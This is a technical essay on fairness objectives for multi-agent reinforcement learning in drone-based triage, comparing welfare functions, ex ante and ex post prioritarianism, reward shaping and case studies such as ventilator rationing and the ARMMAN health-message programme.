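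Trannoy argues that, for households, weighting by need only appears to conflict with anonymity. When family members share goods such as housing, the function g in a need-weighted sum doesn't measure any individual's well-being, so it is a mistake to apply anonymity to it. Trannoy therefore concludes that all the reasons favour weighting by need. Ebert and Moyes (2003), in *Equivalence Scales Reconsidered*, do see a conflict between equalizing living standards and treating individuals symmetrically. Trannoy's argument is hard to carry over to triage, because ten critical patients don't share a treatment as a family shares housing.

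### What each design gives up

Each of the four designs violates some of these axioms to satisfy others. The last column assumes that every patient counts separately and that service rates are the measure.

| Design | What it gives up | When the favoured class is large |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed class weights | Anonymity and Pigou-Dalton | It can take all the capacity |
| Concave welfare with class weights | Anonymity, Pigou-Dalton, and any limit on adding up small gains | Other classes' rates shrink towards zero |
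| Maximin and leximin | Adding up gains across people; also strong Pareto (maximin) or continuity (leximin) | One neglected patient can hold back the whole class |
| Floors, then class weights | Anonymity above the floor, and composition up | It gets whatever the floors leave |

Generalized Gini functions fall between the second and third rows. They give up separability and, if the weights are geometric, replication invariance as well.

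A designer can ask clinicians whether a critical patient who would barely benefit should still come first, use past disasters to estimate the size of each class, and check flight records for how often promised deliveries fail. This information helps with the choice, but it cannot settle whether slightly better odds for thousands of critical patients could justify never visiting one stable patient. If the designer thinks not, the objective needs a floor or something close to maximin. Otherwise, the designer can use a concave sum, which should count patients one by one instead of averaging over each class.

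## Fair on average or fair in every episode

Service rates such as (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) can describe one disaster or an average over many. A policy can serve two classes equally on average and still abandon one or the other in every disaster.

Suppose the drones have treated every critical patient and have time for twenty more treatments. Twenty urgent patients are waiting at one site and twenty stable patients at another. One policy flips a coin at the start of the episode and treats only the patients at the winning site. Another policy visits both sites, but the trip between them takes as long as two treatments, so it treats nine patients at each.

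| | Coin flip | Both sites |
|---|---|---|
| Service rates in one episode (urgent, stable) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0.45, 0.45) |
| Average service rates | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.45, 0.45) |
| Welfare of expected returns (maximin) | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Expected welfare (maximin) | 0 | 0.45 |

The *welfare of expected returns* is the welfare function applied to the classes' average returns over many episodes. *Expected welfare* is the average of the scores the welfare function gives to individual episodes. The first measure favours the coin flip, while the second favours visiting both sites. The geometric mean of the two rates, which ranks allocations as Nash welfare does, gives the same scores as maximin here.

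A weighted sum gives the same score in either order, so the choice matters only for non-linear objectives and for floors. The coin flip meets a floor of 0.2 on average service but breaks the same floor in every episode.

### Two principles that prioritarians cannot combine

Philosophers and economists treat this as a question about risk. *Ex post* prioritarianism applies a concave function to each person's well-being in each possible outcome, sums the results, and averages those sums across outcomes, which gives expected welfare. *Ex ante* prioritarianism applies the function to each person's expected well-being and then sums, which gives the welfare of expected returns.

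Each view satisfies an axiom that the other violates. Under *State Dominance*, an option is better if it leads to a better outcome however chance turns out. Under *Ex Ante Pareto*, two options are equally good if everyone has the same expected well-being in both, and an option is better if it raises somebody's expected well-being and lowers nobody's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a two-person example to show that no prioritarian rule for risky choices can satisfy both axioms.

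| | Heads | Tails | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble: Carlie | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Gamble: Dave | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Safe option: each | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The Pigou-Dalton principle implies that 50 each is better than 80 and 20. The safe option therefore gives a better outcome on both heads and tails, so State Dominance ranks it higher. But Carlie and Dave each expect 50 from either option, so Ex Ante Pareto ranks the options equally.

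The conflict gets worse if the safe option gives each person less on average. If the concave function is the square root, 80 and 20 are exactly as good as 45 each. A safe option of 48 each is therefore better than the gamble however the coin lands, even though both people expect 2 less from it than from the gamble.

The designer of the drone system faces the same choice. If they flip a coin to choose a site, they know in advance that they will consider the outcome worse than sending drones to both sites. But sending drones to both sites lowers every patient's chance of treatment from 50% to 45%, and two fewer people get treated.

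The encyclopedia also describes a compromise, which replaces each outcome with its *equally distributed equivalent*, the level that would be just as good if everyone had it. For 80 and 20 this is 45. Averaging these equivalents still ranks the safe 48 higher, so the compromise also violates Ex Ante Pareto. It differs from ex post prioritarianism when everyone shares the same luck, as when a coin toss gives everybody 100 or everybody 0 and the alternative is a certain 30 each. Ex post prioritarianism with square roots ranks the certain 30 higher, although the gamble creates no inequality and everyone expects 50 from it. The compromise ranks the gamble higher. But it is not separable for risky choices, so its ranking can depend on people whom the decision cannot affect.

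All of this assumes that an option's value for a person equals their expected well-being under it. Ex post prioritarianism satisfies both axioms if a sure 50 is better for Carlie than the gamble, and if the curve that describes her attitude to risk is the same one that prioritarians use to weigh well-being between people.

### What medical lotteries justify

The earlier case of one trip and two equally sick patients supports the ex ante view. The welfare of expected returns is higher if a coin toss decides who gets treated than if the patient whose name comes first in the alphabet always does. Expected welfare is the same under both policies, because one patient gets treated either way and, by anonymity, welfare doesn't depend on which one.

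Lotteries are rare in health care, according to *Lottery or Triage?*, although Oregon once used one to allocate places in its Medicaid programme. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, widely cited recommendations favoured random allocation over first come, first served for patients with similar prognoses.

*Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes a lottery with something like class weights. A Pennsylvania hospital system had 450 doses of a protective drug for 10,834 patients with severely weakened immune systems. Most patients got one entry, but the 1,800 from disadvantaged neighbourhoods got two. Those 1,800 patients won 29.1% of the doses, compared with 16.6% in simulations of an unweighted lottery. Each had about a 1 in 14 chance of winning, versus about 1 in 28 for everyone else.

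Only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug, and many others declined it or did not answer the telephone. Black patients made up 9.1% of the winners but 2.4% of those treated, so a fair lottery for offers did not produce fair chances of treatment. The hospital system repeated the lottery roughly every two weeks as new supplies arrived and eventually offered the drug to every patient in the group, so equality of chances gave way to something much closer to equality of outcomes, at least in offers.

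This lottery drew individual patients, so both groups won doses in the first round. The drones' coin flip decides the outcome for all twenty people in a class at once. If the drones instead drew twenty names from the forty, each patient would have the same chance as with the coin flip, but both classes would almost certainly get some service. The case for medical lotteries therefore supports drawing lots among patients, but not between classes unless visiting both sites takes a lot of extra resources.

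Whether the coin flip has lower expected welfare than visiting both sites also depends on who counts as a user. If each patient is a user, with a well-being of 1 if treated and 0 if untreated, the coin flip always produces twenty ones and twenty zeros. Visiting both sites produces only eighteen ones, so the coin flip now has higher expected welfare too.

The same change removes much of the protection that concavity offers. When each patient has only two possible levels, a concave function adds the same amount for every treatment. With class weights outside the function, the objective becomes a weighted count of treatments, which in the original triage problem gives (1, 0.2, 0) and leaves the stable class untreated. The earlier calculations with one term per patient avoided this because they used the class's service rate, which is a patient's chance of treatment if the drones draw lots within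 the class. A designer who wants protection in every episode can use that episode's service rates in the same calculation, which still counts each patient and penalizes an episode in which a whole class gets nothing.

### Agents trained on each criterion

Machine learning researchers call the welfare of expected returns *scalarised expected returns*, and they call expected welfare *expected scalarised returns*. They usually advise choosing between the two based on how often a policy runs and for whom. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends expected welfare when a user's benefit comes from a single run. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends it when each episode serves a different user, because returns then do not accumulate.

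This advice implies that the drones should maximize expected welfare. A stable patient abandoned in today's disaster gains nothing when the coin flip favours stable patients in the next one. An ex ante prioritarian would reply that the patient had a fair chance, so the advice does not settle the moral question.

In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) show that trained agents behave differently under the two criteria. They trained a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers, using a sum of logarithms as the welfare function, and examined 100 episodes of each policy. The policy trained on expected welfare served both groups in every episode. The policy trained on the welfare of expected returns, also a fairness objective, reproduced the coin flip by serving only one group in each episode, sometimes the first and sometimes the second.

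After serving the first group three times, the taxi trained on expected welfare switched to the second group, while the taxi trained on the welfare of expected returns kept serving the first. In a navigation task with three goals, optimizing the welfare of expected returns produced higher average returns but much more variation between episodes. Kim and colleagues also define a family of objectives between the two criteria, which apply part of the welfare function's curvature within each episode and the rest to the averages. As they shifted more of the curvature to the averages, one-sided episodes gradually replaced balanced ones.

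In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue for expected welfare with an example much like the coin flip above. They don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode and balances out only over several. Their main welfare function is the geometric mean, which is the equally distributed equivalent for logarithms, so their objective is the encyclopedia's compromise. In the experiments they switch to a sum of logarithms, which ranks single outcomes the same way but can rank risky policies differently.

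*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues instead that a designer must maximize the welfare of expected returns, because the welfare function is non-linear and expected welfare therefore "cannot theoretically ensure fairness". But non-linearity shows only that the two criteria differ, and the taxi that served one group at a time was maximizing the welfare of expected returns.

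### Chance, memory and Bellman's principle

The Bellman equation fails for non-linear welfare functions in general, not just the logarithm discussed earlier. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that these functions do not distribute over immediate and future returns. This undermines Bellman's principle that the best way to continue depends only on the current state.

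When the goal is to maximize the welfare of expected returns, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, as it did for the Gini function. Kim and colleagues point out that the value of one action then depends on how often the policy takes the others, so a learning algorithm has to optimize all the probabilities together.

Under expected welfare, the best policy may need a record of past returns. In an example from Fan and colleagues, chance gives one unit to one of n users, and the agent then gives one unit to every user except one. An agent that remembers who was lucky skips that user, and everyone ends with one unit. An agent that sees only the current state has to guess whom to skip. If it guesses wrong, someone ends with nothing and the geometric mean is zero, so its expected welfare is at most 1/n, compared with 1 for the agent that remembers.

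The problem becomes standard again if the state also includes the total each class has received so far, and the reward for each action is the resulting increase in welfare. If welfare is the sum of the square roots of deliveries to each class, a class's first delivery gives a reward of 1, its second 0.41 and its third 0.32, which add up to √3, the welfare from three deliveries. The rewards over an episode sum to the welfare of its final totals minus the welfare when all totals are zero, so any standard algorithm can maximize expected welfare.

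Fairness in every episode requires a larger state, which includes how much each class has received so far. With ten patients in each of three classes, the number of deliveries to each class can be anything from 0 to 10. This gives up to 11³ = 1,331 combinations of delivery counts for every original state, although some drone systems already observe who has been served. With continuous rewards, the number of possible totals is unlimited. Kim and colleagues train from a fixed set of recorded episodes, which must also cover the relevant totals.

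*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older allocations less weight. If each class receives at most one unit per step and its running total shrinks by a tenth each step, the total can never exceed 10. However, a class neglected long ago loses its claim to compensation.

Fan and colleagues show that some of the difficulty is unavoidable. If an agent meets a series of indivisible items and gives each one to a user, the policy that maximizes Nash welfare is also the best division of the items, and no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to that division in general (unless P = NP). They note that an efficient method exists for the Nash welfare of expected returns when the states can be listed. Requiring fairness in every episode therefore makes the problem harder.

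Their own algorithm keeps its table small by storing one estimated future return per user for each state and action. To choose an action, it adds the returns each user has collected so far to these estimates and picks the action whose totals give the highest welfare. The estimates provably converge, but the resulting policy is not necessarily the best one.

They tested it on a taxi serving several routes and on an agent gathering three resources, with 50 runs each. It reached higher Nash welfare than both the best weighted sum and the same table used without the record of past returns. In the taxi test, no set of weights led the taxi to deliver passengers on every route. A simple scheme that specialized in one route for 227 steps and then moved to the next came close, but it did worse at gathering resources.

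### What the inference-time method optimizes

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* also uses the enlarged state, but to make an existing agent fairer without retraining it. The agent has already been trained to maximize a plain sum. The method trains a separate network, QFair, on recordings of the agent with some random actions mixed in. QFair estimates how much each action will add to a generalized Gini function, given the state and the returns so far. During deployment, the system adds a multiple of this estimate to the agent's preference for each action.

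By the paper's theorem, the rewards in each episode of the enlarged problem add up to the welfare of that episode's final totals. Solving the problem therefore maximizes expected welfare, the criterion the paper rejects. This contradicts the paper's statement that the solution maximizes the welfare of expected returns.

The coin flip illustrates the error. With Gini weights of 2/3 on the lower rate and 1/3 on the higher, each one-sided episode scores 0.33, while visiting both sites scores 0.45. The enlarged problem therefore ranks visiting both sites above the coin flip, whereas the stated objective ranks the coin flip higher because its average rates score 0.5. Kim and colleagues use the same kind of reward and correctly identify the result as expected welfare.

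The evaluation uses the stated objective again, averaging the returns over 100 episodes before applying the Gini function, so the method is trained on one criterion and scored on the other. The scores still have some meaning, because expected welfare is a lower bound on the welfare of expected returns, but they cannot show whether individual episodes were fair.

In a wildlife conservation test with two species, the adjusted agents produced the most even populations and the highest minimum. The results were weaker with more objectives. These are the average returns for PPO on a farm with four crops and a maze with three resources:

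| Training | Farm: total | Farm: lowest crop | Maze: total | Maze: lowest resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 700 | 0.01 | 290 | 0.03 |
| Plain sum, then QFair | 804 | 0.03 | 296 | 0.22 |
| Gini function from the start | 483 | 52 | 280 | 57 |

QFair raised the total and made the returns somewhat more even, but it did not prevent starvation in either environment, since the worst-off objective still received almost nothing. One likely reason is that QFair only reweights the original agent's actions, and an agent that hardly ever harvests a crop provides few examples of harvesting it.

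### What a scalar reward can express

Writing a better reward for the current state and action usually cannot avoid these complications. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider several rewards, one for each objective, and a rule for combining their expected returns. They prove that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as the rule only when the rule amounts to a weighted sum.

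Maximin fails this test unless the same objective is lowest under every policy. A rule that maximizes one return once another has reached a floor also fails, except in trivial cases. A second theorem shows that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no reward can make every episode's return equal to the logarithm of its return under a given non-trivial reward. The same is true for any other curved, increasing function.

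These results assume the reward must rank every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate defend this requirement because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to guide the choice among imperfect ones. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, but the designer would have to know the right policy in advance.

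Skalse and Abate compare their first theorem to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Harsanyi assumed that a group, like its members, ranks risky options by expected utility, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever each member's expected utility is the same under both. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The second assumption is the indifference part of Ex Ante Pareto, so Harsanyi's theorem and the Carlie and Dave example show the same conflict. An ordinary reward avoids this conflict by being utilitarian, with or without weights.

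Both of Skalse and Abate's theorems assume a fixed set of states. Adding past returns to the state lets an ordinary reward express expected welfare, but not a non-linear welfare function of expected returns. That function depends on what the policy does across all episodes, which can't be determined from any single one. A designer who wants fairness on average needs an algorithm that works directly with average returns, such as the one by Ju and colleagues.

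CEDA's fairness reward appears to measure fairness within each episode. If the simulator computes it once at the end of each episode from that episode's service rates, a coin-flipping fleet would get a low fairness score in every episode.

### What would settle the choice

In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) suggest asking how quickly harm builds up. In their example, three workers share tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A large dose can injure someone in a day, while smaller doses do damage over a month or years. A schedule trained on monthly totals rotated the workers so that each stayed near the monthly limit. One trained on long-run averages protected two workers and, in their word, "sacrificed" the third.

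That sacrifice comes largely from their S-shaped measure of harm, on which extra exposure hardly matters once a worker is far over the limit. Averaging alone would not produce it. They also used a different learning algorithm for each criterion and only three runs, so the experiment is only an illustration. But the question about timescale applies to other systems too. A patient who needs a drug within the hour cannot wait for a later episode to make up for a missed delivery. If drones restock the same village clinics every week and each clinic holds a month's supply, missing a week does little harm, so a four-week average is a better test of fairness than a single trip.

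The designer also needs to know how many treatments are lost by serving every class. In the two-site example, maximin on each episode would send the drones to both sites even if they could then treat only one patient at each, instead of twenty at one. If the objective is the sum of the square roots of the two service rates, the drones would visit both sites only if they could treat more than five patients at each. Clinicians can say which of these trade-offs they would accept, and whether it matters that the untreated patients all belong to one class or one village.

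Flight records can show how often each class got no service, and therefore whether the choice between fairness on average and fairness in every episode makes a practical difference. By the end of training, CEDA's drones served at least 92% of each class on average, so they could have left a class with no service in at most 8% of episodes. In the slower flight simulation, the fleet served about 70% of patients. If that average held for each class, a class could have received nothing in up to 30% of episodes.

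## Why training can neglect a class the objective protects

A designer who trains drones can't choose the best outcome directly, although welfare economics assumes that someone can once the outcomes are ranked. Training may end at a worse outcome, and the reward that guides it only approximates the welfare function. Under CEDA's single reward, the share of patients served ranged from 54% to 96%, depending on the learning algorithm.

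A weighted sum of logarithms ranks (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) highest in the triage problem, but drones trained on it could still ignore the stable class. If they do, either training failed to find the better policy, or turning the welfare function into a reward changed which policy is best.

### What reward shaping can change

Designers often add *shaping* terms, extra rewards that guide an agent towards the real ones, but these can backfire. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm taught an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal and did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

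Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form a shaping term must have to avoid this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the learner's discount factor. Over an episode, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, and cancels. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added term can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

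With several agents, the usual target is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy alone. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that adding potential-based terms to the reward leaves the equilibria unchanged. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds that only potential-based terms are guaranteed to do this.

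A potential-based term therefore can't protect a class that the optimal policy neglects. But a fairness bonus added at the end of an episode, as CEDA's appears to be, can change which policy is optimal, because the bonus depends on how the episode went and nothing cancels it.

If the potential is minus the distance to the nearest unserved patient and there is no discounting, a drone earns a point for each cell it flies towards that patient. When it delivers and the next patient is 20 cells away, the potential drops from 0 to −20 and the drone loses 20 points, which it earns back on the next flight. A designer might well remove this loss because it looks like a penalty for delivering. The shaping term would then no longer be potential-based, and routes with longer flights between patients would earn more.

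With the charge in place, the term affects only the course of learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for common algorithms that keep a table of value estimates, shaping has the same effect as adding the state's potential to each initial estimate. Distance shaping therefore starts the agent with higher estimates for states near a patient of any class, which may delay its discovery of patients who live far away.

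An agent's initial value estimates can greatly affect how long it takes to find a goal. Wiewiora cites results showing that, in tasks with a single goal, an agent whose initial estimates are too low may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once. If the estimates are too high and actions are deterministic, the time is only polynomial. A designer worried about a remote class could give states near it a high potential. The drones would then try serving it early in training, though they would keep doing so only if the underlying reward made it worthwhile.

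The guarantee covers optimal policies and equilibria, which deep learning may not reach. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used a discount factor of 1 in the shaping term and 0.95 in most of its learners, although the theorem requires the two to be equal, and found that the mismatch had little practical effect. It also notes that deep Q-networks have no proven guarantee of optimality even without shaping.

### Teams that settle on the wrong equilibrium

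A team with a shared reward can get stuck below its best score even when each drone makes the best choice given what the others do. Suppose stable patients live at a remote site and need a load that takes two drones to carry. The team scores 8 if both drones go there, 6 if both serve a nearby site, and 3 if they split up. If both are serving the nearby site, either one would lower the score from 6 to 3 by leaving alone. Going to the remote site raises the expected score only if the other drone goes there more than three-eighths of the time. Early in training, it may go much less often because the nearby site is easier to find.

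Garrido-Merchán calls this the equilibrium-selection gap between centralized planning and decentralized execution. A central planner chooses the pair of actions directly, while separate learners must each predict the actions of others whose behavior keeps changing as they learn.

Devlin and Kudenko measured the effect in a small game. The first of two agents chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one, where the agents earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, they learned the best joint policy 72% of the time. Potential-based shaping that favoured coordination raised this to 100%, while potential-based shaping that favoured mismatched actions lowered it to zero, because the agents settled on the safe branch. A bonus for mismatching that was not potential-based taught them to mismatch. So a shaping term that leaves the objective intact can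 still determine whether agents learn the policy that is best for everyone.

### Discounting makes slow neglect cheap

At a discount factor of 0.995, a penalty 220 steps away counts for 0.995²²⁰, or about a third, of its full value. CEDA's patients die after 220 steps without a delivery, and the death of a stable patient carries a penalty of 30 points. When the patient first appears, that penalty is discounted to about 10 points, less than the flat bonus of 12 for delivering to anyone.

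Discounting hardly affects the balance between classes in CEDA, because every patient has the same timer. More realistic timers would change that. If a critical patient would die in 20 steps and a stable one in 220, the discounted penalties would be 41 and 10. Considering these penalties alone, a drone should visit the stable patient first only if that trip takes less than about a quarter as long as the trip to the critical patient, compared with two thirds without discounting. The stable patient's discounted penalty grows as the timer runs down, but under a lasting shortage new critical patients keep arriving.

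Some preference for the critical patient is reasonable, since the stable one can wait. But discounting also makes the later death count for less, which few clinicians would accept. A discount factor of 0.9995 would count it at about 90% of its full weight, but each estimate would then have to cover a much longer period, making it noisier and slower to learn.

### Fairness among agents and fairness among patients

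Suppose four drones make the twelve deliveries in the triage problem, three each, with ten going to critical patients and two to urgent ones. The drones' workloads are equal, but the stable class gets nothing. A method that equalizes the agents' rewards would leave this allocation unchanged.

Grupen, Selman and Lee's *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (2021) studied this kind of fairness in a simulation where three pursuers chase an evader and earn 50 points for a capture. When each pursuer was rewarded only for its own captures, the team did no better than pursuers that simply ran at the evader. With a shared reward, they learned to cooperate and performed well even at half the evader's speed, but one pursuer made most of the captures while the other two herded the evader towards it.

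Grupen and colleagues call a team fair if the distribution of rewards does not depend on which agent is which. They give all the pursuers identical policy networks and prove that this makes the team fair if the pursuers are equally capable and equally likely to start in each position. The team is fair only on average, since one pursuer may still make every capture in a given episode.

The constraint prevents the pursuers from taking on fixed roles, and their success fell quickly once their speed dropped below 0.9 of the evader's. A softer version, which only penalizes differences between the agents' actions, barely reduced their success at speeds down to about 0.8 of the evader's.

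The drones' roles also affect patients. The best way to reach a remote class of stable patients may be to station one drone there, even though it would make fewer deliveries than the others. Equalizing deliveries per drone would discourage this, although drones with very unequal workloads can serve every class well.

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) considers agents that each pursue their own reward. At each stage, one agent leads and the others respond. A *mediator*, a separate learning program, chooses the leader so as to maximize the lowest return among the agents. In one game, the leader can collect a resource that gives the leader a reward of 5 and the follower 1, or one that gives each of them 4.

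Choosing leaders by expected fairness alone was often not enough. The mediator also had to consider what each agent had earned so far and threaten to transfer rewards after the last step, when agents would otherwise have no reason to behave. The full version did better than fixed, alternating or elected leaders in the tests.

The mediator compares the agents' returns, so it would protect patients only if each agent represented a different group of patients, as when every clinic owns its own drone, or if the designer gave the mediator the patients' returns instead.

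### Few samples, noisy minimums and rescaled rewards

A learning algorithm has the least data about the people it serves least often. If one drone flight in fifty goes to a stable patient, 1,000 flights produce 20 observations of these deliveries, and the estimate of their average benefit has a standard error about seven times as large as 1,000 observations would give. If the first few deliveries happen to go badly, the drones may stop serving stable patients and never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

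Noise also distorts estimates of welfare functions that depend on the worst-off class. Suppose a policy serves three classes at a true rate of 0.5 each, and the designer estimates each rate from 25 patients. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, and the lowest of the three averages about 0.42. A second policy has true rates of 0.45, 0.9 and 0.9. Its first class almost always has the lowest estimate, so the estimated minimum averages about 0.45. The noisy estimates therefore favour the second policy on average, although maximin ranks the first higher on the true rates.

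The bias is greatest when classes are nearly equal, so it works against the policies maximin is supposed to find. It shrinks with more data. With 2,500 patients per class, the first policy's estimated minimum would average 0.49. Leximin is even more fragile because, as shown earlier, it depends on exact ties.

Programmers also routinely rescale rewards to make training more stable, often by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. This is harmless in many single-reward problems with episodes of fixed length, but it can change what a welfare function favours:

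| Change to the classes' returns | Maximin and generalized Gini | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all by the same positive number | No effect | No effect |
| Add the same number to all | No effect | Can change the ranking |
| Multiply each class by its own positive number | Can change the ranking | No effect |
| Add a different number to each class | Can change the ranking | Can change the ranking |

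Subtracting each class's own average service rate can remove protection altogether. If two classes have average rates of 0.9 and 0.1, both averages become zero after the subtraction, so they no longer show which class is neglected.

### Rationing ventilators with a fairness reward

Li, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, trained a network to ration ventilators using the records of 11,773 intensive-care admissions between March 2020 and January 2023, which the published version (2025) says came from Northwestern Medicine. All the patients had received ventilators, so the shortage was simulated. Each day the network chose which new patients would get the available ventilators. The main experiment assumed that patients kept a ventilator until they no longer needed it and that anyone refused one died.

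The reward was 1 for a patient discharged alive and −1 for a death, with a small penalty for each ventilator in use. A further penalty applied when the ethnic and racial make-up of the patients who had received ventilators differed from that of everyone who had needed one. The study shows what a fairness reward does to a trained policy under a real pattern of demand, although these groups are not priority classes.

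The table gives results for 40 ventilators, when peak demand was 85. A survival of 100% means as many patients survived as would have with no shortage. SOFA is a score of organ failure, and the multiprinciple protocol combines it with other illnesses and age. The last column is the lowest group's allocation rate divided by the highest group's.

| Protocol | Survival | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White | Lowest ÷ highest |
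|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2% | 75.0% | 75.7% | 76.1% | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Youngest first | 77.2% | 75.6% | 81.7% | 84.4% | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| SOFA | 80.9% | 75.1% | 73.6% | 78.7% | 79.1% | 92.4% |
| Decision tree | 76.2% | 79.6% | 75.1% | 77.3% | 75.6% | 94.4% |
| Multiprinciple | 82.0% | 77.9% | 74.3% | 82.0% | 78.8% | 90.7% |
| Network, no fairness term | 84.8% | 78.0% | 72.5% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
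| Network with fairness term | 85.4% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 82.8% | 95.2% |

The network trained only for survival saved more patients than any existing protocol but gave Black patients the lowest allocation rate in the table. Adding the fairness term raised their rate by 7.5 percentage points and lowered White patients' rate by 1.7. Given the size of each group in the test data, about 53 more Black patients and 57 fewer White patients received a ventilator.

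A perfectly fair lottery scores 96.9% in the last column rather than 100%, because chance alone makes some group the lowest, and the test data included only 239 Asian patients. The fair network's 95.2% is therefore close to the highest score we can expect in practice.

The reward may explain part of the original gap. Black patients spent 5.9 days on a ventilator on average and White patients 4.3, although slightly fewer Black patients died. A longer stay keeps a machine from other patients and delays the reward for survival. With a discount factor of 0.95 per day, a discharge after 5.9 days counts for 0.74, compared with 0.80 after 4.3. But Hispanic patients had the longest stays, at 6.5 days, and the network still gave them 81.7%, so length of stay can't be the whole explanation.

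Survival was higher with the fairness term than without it (85.4% against 84.8%, with standard deviations of about 0.2 over ten runs). Adding another goal could not have raised survival if training had already found the policy with the highest survival, so the network without the fairness term must have missed a policy that saved more people and was also fairer. This may be partly because its training reward, which included discounting and a penalty for ventilator use, differed slightly from the survival rate that Li and colleagues measured, or because the test patients differed from the training patients.

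Li and colleagues multiplied the fairness penalty by 1,000. At the level of imbalance in the network without the fairness term, the resulting penalty is about 1.4 points a day, less than the 2-point difference between a survival and a death. They chose this multiplier because survival began to fall at higher values. With a multiplier of a million, the network optimized for equality and gave little weight to survival. When they instead removed the reward for survival, the network did about as well as the lottery (76.0% survival).

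They also trained the network on fixed records of decisions made by existing protocols:

| Protocol that produced the training data | Lowest ÷ highest under that protocol | Lowest ÷ highest after training |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 96.9% | 91.7% |
| SOFA | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Multiprinciple | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| Youngest first | 86.4% | 94.7% |

The two fairest protocols produced the least fair networks. Li and colleagues explain that a lottery rarely makes unequal allocations, so training includes few examples of the penalty and the network doesn't learn to avoid it. The results fit this explanation, though the differences are not much larger than the variation between runs. All four networks had nearly the same survival rate.

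Li and colleagues report who received ventilators but not survival by group, so the study doesn't show whether equal access produced equal benefit. The patients also came from a single health system.

### Choosing a reward by its results

A designer can also try many rewards and compare the policies they produce. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, built a system that does this for restless bandits, the *Social Choice Language Model*. A health worker types a request such as "prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries", and a language model writes 20 candidate reward functions as code. The system simulates the policy that each one produces and scores it separately on each part of the request. It then selects the reward function with the highest sum, product or minimum of these scores, depending on which welfare function the user chose.

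Verma and colleagues tested it on data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers by telephone. Health workers can call only some of the mothers to encourage them to listen. In the simulation, they could call 210 of 2,100 at each of twelve steps. Real calls were so rare that estimates of their effect were noisy, and the simulation used synthetic estimates instead.

In an earlier system, the language model both wrote the rewards and chose among them. It sometimes picked a reward that strongly favoured one group, or one that was worse for both groups than another candidate. Choosing by simulated scores and a welfare function increased both the total gain and the smaller of the two groups' gains, whichever of the three welfare functions the user selected. When a language model scored the candidates in place of the simulation, the results were worse but still better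 than the earlier system's.

A second test asked whether the system could avoid side effects on groups that the request did not mention. For example, favouring poorer mothers might take calls away from better-educated ones. The first column of figures is the summed percentage change for the prioritized groups, and the second measures how far benefits shifted between other groups:

| Method | Gain for prioritized groups | Unintended shift |
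|---|---|---|
| Language model chooses | 6.8 | 0.30 |
| The same, asked to avoid side effects | −0.3 | 0.28 |
| Welfare function chooses | 13.1 | 0.32 |
| The same, with side effects scored | 15.4 | 0.10 |

Telling the language model to avoid side effects barely reduced them and eliminated the gain, while scoring the side effects cut the shift by two thirds. But the welfare function represents the parts of the request, not the people, so a group the request doesn't mention is protected only if the user adds a clause for it.

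Verma and colleagues prove that the system tolerates some error in the scores. Suppose every estimated score is between a and 1/a times the true score, for some a between 0 and 1. The chosen candidate's true welfare is then at least a times its estimated welfare. That estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best candidate, which is at least a times that candidate's true welfare. The loss is therefore at most 1 − a² of the best candidate's welfare, or 19% if a is 0.9. The condition is hardest to meet for a neglected group, because when the true score is close to zero, even a small error is a large fraction of it.

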